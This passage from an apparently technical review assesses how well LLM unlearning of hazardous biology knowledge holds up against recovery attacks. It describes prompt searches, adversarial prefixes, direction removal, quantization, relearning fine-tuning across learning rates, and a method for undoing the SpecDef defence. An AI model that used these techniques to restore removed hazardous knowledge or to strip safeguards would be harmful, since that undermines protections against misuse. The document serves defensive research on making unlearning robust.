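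Other methods can be vulnerable to simple prompts. ELM trains a model to write as a novice in the subject would, and its Zephyr version scored 26.6% on hazardous biology questions. Placing school and college biology questions before each hazardous one raised the score to 55.8%, and one of the conversational attacks raised it to 54.1%. Harmless context can therefore bring back hidden knowledge when the unlearning method leaves the model able to use it.

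### Scores that suggest a single letter

Example questions lowered the scores of models trained with NPO and SimNPO. On Zephyr-7B, SimNPO's biology score fell from 45.6% to about 27%, while the original model scored 64% to 65% with the same examples. On Llama-3-8B, SimNPO scored 24.67% with each of three sets of examples and with both conversational attacks.

That is 314 correct answers out of 1,273 in all five conditions. A model guessing at random would get exactly 314 right about once in 40 attempts. As with the boundary questions, the simplest explanation is that the model picked the same letter every time, and that letter is the right answer to 314 questions. NPO on Zephyr-7B scored 24.74%, or 315 correct answers, in four of the same five conditions, which would fit a model that picked a different letter only about once.

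The cyber results show a similar repetition. SimNPO on Llama-3-8B scored 26.57% (528 out of 1,987) under both conversational attacks. The RMU model scored the same under both attacks and with no attack. This is an inference from repeated scores, and counting the letters in the benchmark's answer key and the letters each model chose would settle it.

If the inference is right, the extra text made the models ignore the question, so these scores measure neither knowledge nor resistance to attack. A score of 24.67% after a conversational attack would then reflect the effect of that particular conversation, and a different prompt might still get answers from the model.

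### Searching question by question

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, used a more persistent attack that needs no access to the weights. A second language model writes many versions of a prompt, keeps those that make the correct answer more likely, and revises them. It starts a new search for each question. The team tested the attack on public unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, using 100 biology questions.

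| Attack | NPO | GradDiff | SimNPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 21% | 22% |
| 1,000 attempts without revision | 44% | 24% | 26% |
| Search with revision | 60% | 31% | 33% |

The rise from 25% to 60% for NPO shows that the model's answers can change considerably with the prompt, which a few fixed conversations would not reveal. But the rise isn't comparable with a recovered share, because a question counts as recovered if any of the thousands of prompts tried yields the right letter. A model with no knowledge would also eventually give the right letter if its answers varied with the wording.

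The searching model also has the correct answer, so it can steer the target towards it or put hints in the prompt. An attacker who needed the information wouldn't have that advantage. Diamant and colleagues dropped a similar automated attack from their evaluation because its prompts contained clues. Running the same search for a wrong option would be a useful control. If the search could make the NPO model choose a given wrong letter 60% of the time, the result would show only that the model is easy to steer.

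Accuracy barely changed for the models trained with GradDiff and SimNPO. With 100 questions, a gain of about ten points is close to sampling error, and a model that always chose the same letter would appear just as resistant.

### What a recovered letter proves

A prefix might also contain information itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimate that the prefixes used against RMU could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to record enough answers to score 55% on the biology questions.

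Although a prefix has room for the answers, Łucki and colleagues searched on only six questions, so the search could not have collected the answers to more than a thousand others one by one. A prefix could still get the model to use a general trick, such as choosing the longest option, which scores 46.0%, the same as NPO. RMU's 53.9% and the public NPO checkpoint's 51.7% are too high for that trick alone to explain.

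Feng and colleagues found that a prefix can raise accuracy even in a model that has never undergone unlearning. They trained a small Llama model on the benchmark's answers, used seven questions to search for a prefix on that model, and then put the prefix before the questions for the version without this training. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried information about the answers, or it may have helped a weak model handle multiple choice. Either way, a higher score with a prefix doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed.

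A prefix nearly restored the original accuracy when scoring compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but helped little when scoring compared the probabilities of the full answers. An attacker needs the content of an answer, so the full-answer score is a better measure of the real risk.

Direction removal is less open to this objection, since cancelling one component of the activations can add little new information. A replication posted on an online forum in 2026 applied it to public Llama-3-8B models. The original model scored 73.2% on biology. Direction removal raised the NPO model's score from 26.6% to 56.4%, closing 64% of the gap to the original, and the RMU model's from 28.0% to 53.9%, closing 57%. The NPO result is the best of 16 configurations, so it is slightly inflated. Removing random directions had no significant effect, and MMLU scores stayed flat, so the gain was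 specific to the hazardous subject. GradDiff showed no confirmed recovery.

But the NPO model still wrote incoherent text whatever the question. Its weights evidently contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, which is good evidence that much of the knowledge remains after NPO. Someone who can only read the model's output still gets nothing from it, so the result is poor evidence that direction removal gives an attacker a useful model. Someone with the weights could combine direction removal with fine-tuning, which seems to repair the writing as well.

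The text that RMU models generate isn't a reliable guide either. The same replication examined answers that two RMU-type models changed after the intervention. The model's reasoning supported the correct letter in only 40% to 47% of cases. The figure was 60% to 63% even for questions the models had answered correctly all along, so much of the bad reasoning was there before the intervention.

Łucki and colleagues saw the opposite mismatch with prefixes. They fairly easily found a prefix that made the RMU model answer the hazardous questions fluently and confidently, but the answers were often wrong. The prefixes with the highest multiple-choice accuracy didn't always produce the most fluent text. A judge who looked only for a willing, coherent reply would count some failed attacks as successes and might miss attacks in which the model ranked the right answer first but wrote nonsense.

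### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. People who run open models at home do this routinely, without intending an attack. It could still reverse unlearning if unlearning changed each weight so little that the old and new values round to the same number.

Fan and colleagues found no such effect for biology on Llama-3-8B. NPO's accuracy was 0.28 on the hazardous questions and 0.46 on MMLU, whether the model ran at full precision, 8 bits or 4 bits. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered RMU's accuracy from 0.27 to 0.26 on the hazardous questions and from 0.60 to 0.56 on MMLU. On Qwen2.5-14B, quantization left NPO's accuracy on the hazardous questions at 0.36 and lowered RMU's from 0.32 to 0.29.

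NPO was much less stable on MUSE, where quantizing the model to 4 bits raised its score for knowledge of the books it should have forgotten from 2.1 to 30.3. This may be because unlearning a few books takes smaller changes to the weights than unlearning a whole field of biology. The biology model's heavy loss on MMLU suggests that its weights moved a long way. Comparing how far the weights moved in each case with the size of the rounding step would test this explanation.

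## Variants designed to resist recovery, and how they were tested

Plain NPO loses most of its effect after a few dozen fine-tuning updates, so several groups have added terms to its loss that are meant to make the forgetting last. Most of these terms are designed to keep the loss from changing much when the weights change, which should slow an attacker who starts from the unlearned model.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

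Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) began as a way to make ordinary models generalise better. In their paper on relearning attacks, Fan and colleagues adapt it to unlearning by imagining a defender who chooses the weights θ and an attacker who then changes them by δ:

minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ)] + λ × retain loss(θ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, measured across all the weights, and ρ is the maximum length the attacker is allowed. The attacker wants a high forget loss because the loss is high when the model predicts the hazardous text well. The defender looks for weights where even the worst permitted change leaves the forget loss low.

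Solving the inner problem exactly would mean running an attack at every training step. For a small δ, though, the forget loss is close to a straight line:

forget loss(θ + δ) ≈ forget loss(θ) + δ · g

where g is the gradient of the forget loss at θ. The dot product is largest when δ points along g and is as long as allowed, so the worst change is

δ* = ρ g / ‖g‖

Each training step then goes as follows:

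1. Compute g on a batch of forget-set text.
2. Move the weights temporarily to θ + δ*.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at that point.
4. Go back to θ, add λ times the retain gradient, and take an ordinary step.

This costs one extra gradient per step. Putting δ* into the straight-line approximation gives

SAM forget loss ≈ forget loss(θ) + ρ‖g‖

so SAM is roughly NPO plus a penalty on steepness. An attacker's first steps achieve most where the loss is steep, which is why a flatter loss should slow relearning.

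However, SAM protects only a tiny region around the model's weights. Fan and colleagues set the region's radius, ρ, to 0.01. A full-size early step of AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a step across seven billion weights has a length of about 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.84, more than 80 times ρ. An attacker leaves the protected region with one such update, and any resistance after that depends on the loss staying flat further out. In Fan and colleagues' plots, the loss does look smoother around the NPO+SAM model than around the NPO model.

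The formula also assumes an attacker who reverses the NPO loss, but a real attacker fine-tuning the model minimises the ordinary prediction loss. Once the weight w in NPO's gradient has shrunk, ‖g‖ is small too, so SAM's penalty nearly vanishes even if the prediction loss is still steep.

### How much longer the forgetting lasts

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the loss:

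- **Randomized smoothing (RS)** averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights, three per step, instead of taking the worst one.
- **Gradient penalty (GP)** adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss directly.
- **Curvature regularization (CR)** penalises the change in the gradient over a short move along its own direction.
- **Weight averaging (WA)** averages the weights from every fifth step, starting at step 100 of 125.

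The table shows each Zephyr-7B model's MMLU accuracy, followed by its UE on WMDP-Bio, which was about 0.35 before unlearning. The attacker fine-tuned on passages from the biology forget set, for one epoch unless the row gives another number.

| Measure | NPO | NPO+SAM | NPO+RS | NPO+CR | NPO+GP | NPO+WA | GradDiff+SAM | RMU+SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
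| UE, no attack | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| UE, 20 passages | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| UE, 40 passages | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| UE, 60 passages | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| UE, 20 passages, 2 epochs | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| UE, 20 passages, 3 epochs | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

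After 60 passages, NPO+SAM has a UE of 0.45 and plain NPO has 0.37. The attacker has regained about 74% of the lost accuracy with NPO+SAM, compared with 95% with plain NPO. Linear interpolation between plain NPO's results for 20 and 40 passages gives a UE of 0.45 at about 33 passages, so SAM roughly doubled the amount of text needed to reach that level. SAM also lowered MMLU accuracy by two points.

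SAM resisted recovery much better when the attacker repeated the same 20 passages three times. UE was then 0.59, a recovered share of about 38%, compared with a UE of 0.37 for plain NPO. New text had helped the attacker no more than repetition against plain NPO, but it helped far more than repetition against NPO+SAM. One possible reason is that a larger part of the recovery after NPO+SAM is real relearning from the passages.

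Weight averaging needs no extra gradients and nearly matched SAM after 20 passages, but it had lost most of its advantage after 60. SAM reduces to the gradient penalty under the straight-line approximation, so the two should perform alike if that approximation were exact, but they finished at 0.43 and 0.59 after three epochs. Either SAM does something beyond reducing steepness at θ, or the search over settings suited it better.

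GradDiff's forget loss is the prediction loss with the sign reversed, so it has no mismatch with a real attacker. SAM raised UE after 60 passages by 0.08 for both GradDiff and NPO, so NPO's mismatch doesn't seem to have mattered much in this test. SAM helped RMU least. Fan and colleagues applied the temporary change to layers 1 to 7 of the RMU model and found that changing more layers made it more resistant.

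Fan and colleagues report that a ρ of 0.001 does little and 0.1 hinders unlearning. On the books in MUSE, however, the model still forgot the books completely at 0.1, but its score on material it should have kept fell to 23.9, from 34.7 with plain NPO. They also judged ρ partly by scores after the attack, so they tuned the defence partly to that attack.

Adversarial prefixes did not reduce the unlearning effectiveness (UE) of NPO+SAM or NPO+RS, but they reduced plain NPO's considerably. Fan and colleagues link this difference to the first few tokens of each answer, where plain NPO's predictions under attack stay close to the original model's and smoothing moves them further away. But prefix searches also failed against RMU until Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to it, so a similarly adapted search would be a harder test of NPO+SAM.

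### Protection against harmless fine-tuning

Plain NPO is especially weak against training on unrelated tasks. In the twelve-method comparison, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned an NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B on school arithmetic, film reviews or sentence pairs. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 36% to 60% with arithmetic, 53% with film reviews and 70% with sentence pairs. The RMU version's accuracy stayed between 32% and 36% after the same training.

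NPO+IRM adds an invariance penalty to the NPO loss so that later training on ordinary tasks should disturb the unlearning less. The penalty is based on invariant risk minimization (IRM), an older technique for training one model to work well on several datasets at once. IRM usually multiplies the model's outputs by a number s, keeps s at 1, and penalises the squared gradient of each dataset's loss with respect to s. When the penalty is zero, no slight rescaling of the outputs would improve the model on any of the datasets. NPO+IRM computes its penalty on data unrelated to the forget set.

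Fan and colleagues used GSM8K as the invariance data, with 48 of its arithmetic problems in each unlearning step. On Llama-3-8B, NPO+IRM and NPO+SAM kept more of their unlearning than plain NPO after further training on either the forget set or unrelated tasks. They also resisted adversarial prefixes better.

GSM8K was also one of the three unrelated tasks in the test, so the NPO+IRM model had already been trained on that data. The film reviews and sentence pairs are fairer tests. All fine-tuning used a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵.

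Both hardened models also had entailment scores of 0.00 before any attack, so, like plain NPO, they were already failing to write usable answers to the hazardous questions. Fan and colleagues rank robustness by how much each method's result worsens under attack, which means a model can rank well if its answers are unusable both before and after the attack.

Another approach is distillation, in which a developer adds noise to a model's weights and trains this "student" to copy the outputs of an unlearned "teacher". If the teacher's knowledge is only suppressed, the student should learn the teacher's behaviour without that knowledge, provided that the noise has destroyed the student's own copy. Fan and colleagues mention this defence but don't include it among their twelve methods.

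### Immunization added to NPO

Nguyen and colleagues describe their defence, BECON, as immunization, meaning that it makes a released model hard to fine-tune towards a chosen target. BECON adds two kinds of term to the NPO loss.

The plateau term simulates one step of an attack. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most reduces the prediction loss on hazardous text, measures how far the loss falls, and penalises the fall. For a small ρ, the fall is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so the term closely resembles SAM's steepness penalty. Unlike SAM's penalty, it applies to the prediction loss, which a real attacker minimises, so NPO's shrinking weight w doesn't weaken it.

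The other terms are meant to give the prediction loss a shape that slows gradient descent. Suppose the loss is a bowl whose curvature is σ_max in the steepest direction and σ_min in the flattest. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/σ_max. At a learning rate of 1/σ_max, each step removes a fraction 1/κ of the remaining error in the flattest direction, where κ = σ_max/σ_min is the condition number. With κ = 1,000, halving that error takes about 690 steps.

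Computing these curvatures directly is infeasible for a model with seven billion weights, so Nguyen and colleagues split each batch into smaller groups and used the length of each group's gradient as a stand-in, raising the largest and lowering the smallest. For NPO they used batches of four passages in groups of two, so they compared only two gradients at a time. They gave the curvature terms a weight of 0.005, against 1.0 for the plateau term, so the plateau term probably had most of the effect. In a separate experiment on refusal training, the plateau term alone cut harmful responses from 23.9% to 10.4%, the curvature terms alone cut them only to 20.1%, and the two together cut them to 3.7%.

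On Zephyr-7B, immunized NPO had a UE of 0.64 after fine-tuning on 60 forget-set examples, compared with 0.37 for plain NPO. After three epochs, immunized NPO was still at its starting UE of 0.74, while plain NPO had fallen to 0.49. Immunized NPO's figures are the best for any NPO variant against this kind of attack, and its recovered share after 60 examples was only about 26%.

The attack was light, though, because Nguyen and colleagues updated the weights only once for every four examples, so 60 examples meant 15 updates, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The test also measured only accuracy on hazardous questions. A UE that stays at 0.74 means accuracy stays at 26%, and a collapsed model that always picked the same letter would score about the same.

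In their experiments on refusals, Nguyen and colleagues immunized Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on harmful instructions. The results depended heavily on the attack's settings. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 1.0% of the model's responses were harmful, compared with 34.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 54.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Longer training also raised the share of harmful responses, from 3.4% after 10 epochs to 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that immunization slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Their NPO test used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, at which the refusal model had resisted the attack almost completely.

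### Trying other learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested unlearned models by fine-tuning them at a range of learning rates. They used public versions of Llama-3-8B treated with GradDiff, NPO, NPO+SAM, SimNPO and other methods, trained all the weights on 1,020 of the WMDP-Bio questions, and measured accuracy on another 255. Each run lasted up to 510 steps with six questions per step. It stopped early if accuracy passed 60% or if the model collapsed, defined as a doubling of its perplexity on ordinary text. Learning rates below 10⁻⁶ were too slow to be useful, and those above 3 × 10⁻⁵ made training unstable.

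Each cell of the table gives the number of steps, with the final accuracy in percent in brackets, both averaged over three runs. The last row is for one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data.

| Model | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 48.2 | 93 (60.7) | 30 (65.1) | 20 (61.8) | 20 (62.9) | 10 (60.9) |
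| GradDiff | 22.7 | 510 (44.4) | 223 (57.4) | 90 (61.8) | 70 (61.6) | 50 (62.4) |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510 (50.6) | 66 (61.3) | 46 (61.2) | 40 (61.6) | 46 (63.1) |
| NPO+SAM | 27.5 | 510 (45.6) | 73 (60.5) | 46 (61.7) | 43 (62.6) | 63 (65.1) |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 510 (49.9) | 63 (60.7) | 43 (62.9) | 40 (62.9) | 30 (61.8) |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 (55.8) | 40 (62.5) | 33 (62.6) | 30 (63.4) | 23 (65.1) |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 (30.7) | 126 (60.9) | 76 (62.0) | 66 (63.8) | 66 (61.8) |
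| Filtered data | 40.8 | Not run | Not run | Not run | 510 (47.6) | 126 (61.8) |

None of the unlearning methods prevented relearning. At the lowest learning rate, GradDiff, NPO, NPO+SAM and SimNPO all stayed below 60% for the full 510 steps. Testing only this rate might have made all four look robust. At 8 × 10⁻⁶ and above, all four passed 60% within 90 steps on average. The only other partial exception was GradDiff at 5 × 10⁻⁶, where the runs varied so much that one of the three probably never reached 60%.

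SAM made almost no difference at the middle learning rates. At 10⁻⁵, NPO took 40 steps and NPO+SAM took 43. Judging by the step counts, Rosati and colleagues probably checked accuracy every ten steps. If so, the gap is one extra check in one of three runs. The gap was larger at 3 × 10⁻⁵ (46 steps against 63), but the standard deviations were 25 and 11 steps.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results for NPO+SAM. Those came from training Zephyr-7B on passages, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on questions with their answers. SAM might slow learning from papers but do little against training on questions. However, an attacker can choose the form of the data, and Łucki and colleagues have shown that another language model can turn the papers into thousands of questions.

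The sweep is less conclusive about whether the knowledge was still in the weights. The original model also improved, from 48% to over 60%, so the training must have taught it facts or how to handle the test. It probably taught a good deal about handling the test, because Diamant and colleagues measured 69.1% for Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark without fine-tuning. Some of the rise in the unlearned models must have the same cause.

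The model trained on filtered data helps to separate the two, since it was never trained on most of the material. It began at 40.8%, well above the unlearned models, but at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while NPO passed 60% in 40. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it took 126 steps, twice as many as NPO+SAM. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is a different and smaller one, and even its unfiltered counterpart learns little at rates below 10⁻⁵. It still suggests that the NPO and NPO+SAM models had kept much of what recovery required.

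### What the defences cost an attacker

An attacker who didn't know which learning rate to use could try all five. By the table's averages, that takes 708 steps for NPO and 735 for NPO+SAM, about 4% more, and the attacker could avoid most of the extra steps by starting with 10⁻⁵. The published gains from SAM therefore seem to hold mainly against the original attack, not against someone who has the weights and is willing to run a few experiments.

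Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A flatter loss lets an attacker use a higher learning rate without training becoming unstable, so flattening alone is unlikely to work for long. BECON avoids part of this objection because it also tries to increase the largest curvature. It has not yet been tested as an addition to NPO in a sweep like this one, and its results on refusals suggest that higher learning rates would weaken its protection.

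Rosati and colleagues also built SpecDef, a defence that makes curvature extreme. It multiplies the 25 largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. Applied to the GradDiff model with α = 1,000, SpecDef made every run collapse at all five learning rates, but it blocks harmless fine-tuning just as effectively.

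But an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it by multiplying the inserted layers back into their neighbours. Even if the developer disguised the change, the attacker could spread it over more layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that splitting each of a network's n layers into k reduces the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) and adds at most (k − 1)n layers. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with one altered layer. One extra layer was enough to restore training when α was 100,000, and three when it was a billion. They argue that any defence which works only by slowing down training has this weakness, because the attacker's work grows far more slowly than the obstacle.

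Slowing down training can still be useful when nobody is trying to break the model. A customer who fine-tunes through a company's interface usually wants to improve a product, and the company can limit the learning rate and the number of steps. NPO+IRM and NPO+SAM both reduced accidental recovery from training on unrelated tasks, which is the kind of recovery such a customer might cause. A low learning rate alone doesn't prevent recovery if the data is close to the hazardous subject. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 510 steps on biology questions still brought NPO+SAM's score to 45.6%, less than three points below the original model's score before fine-tuning.
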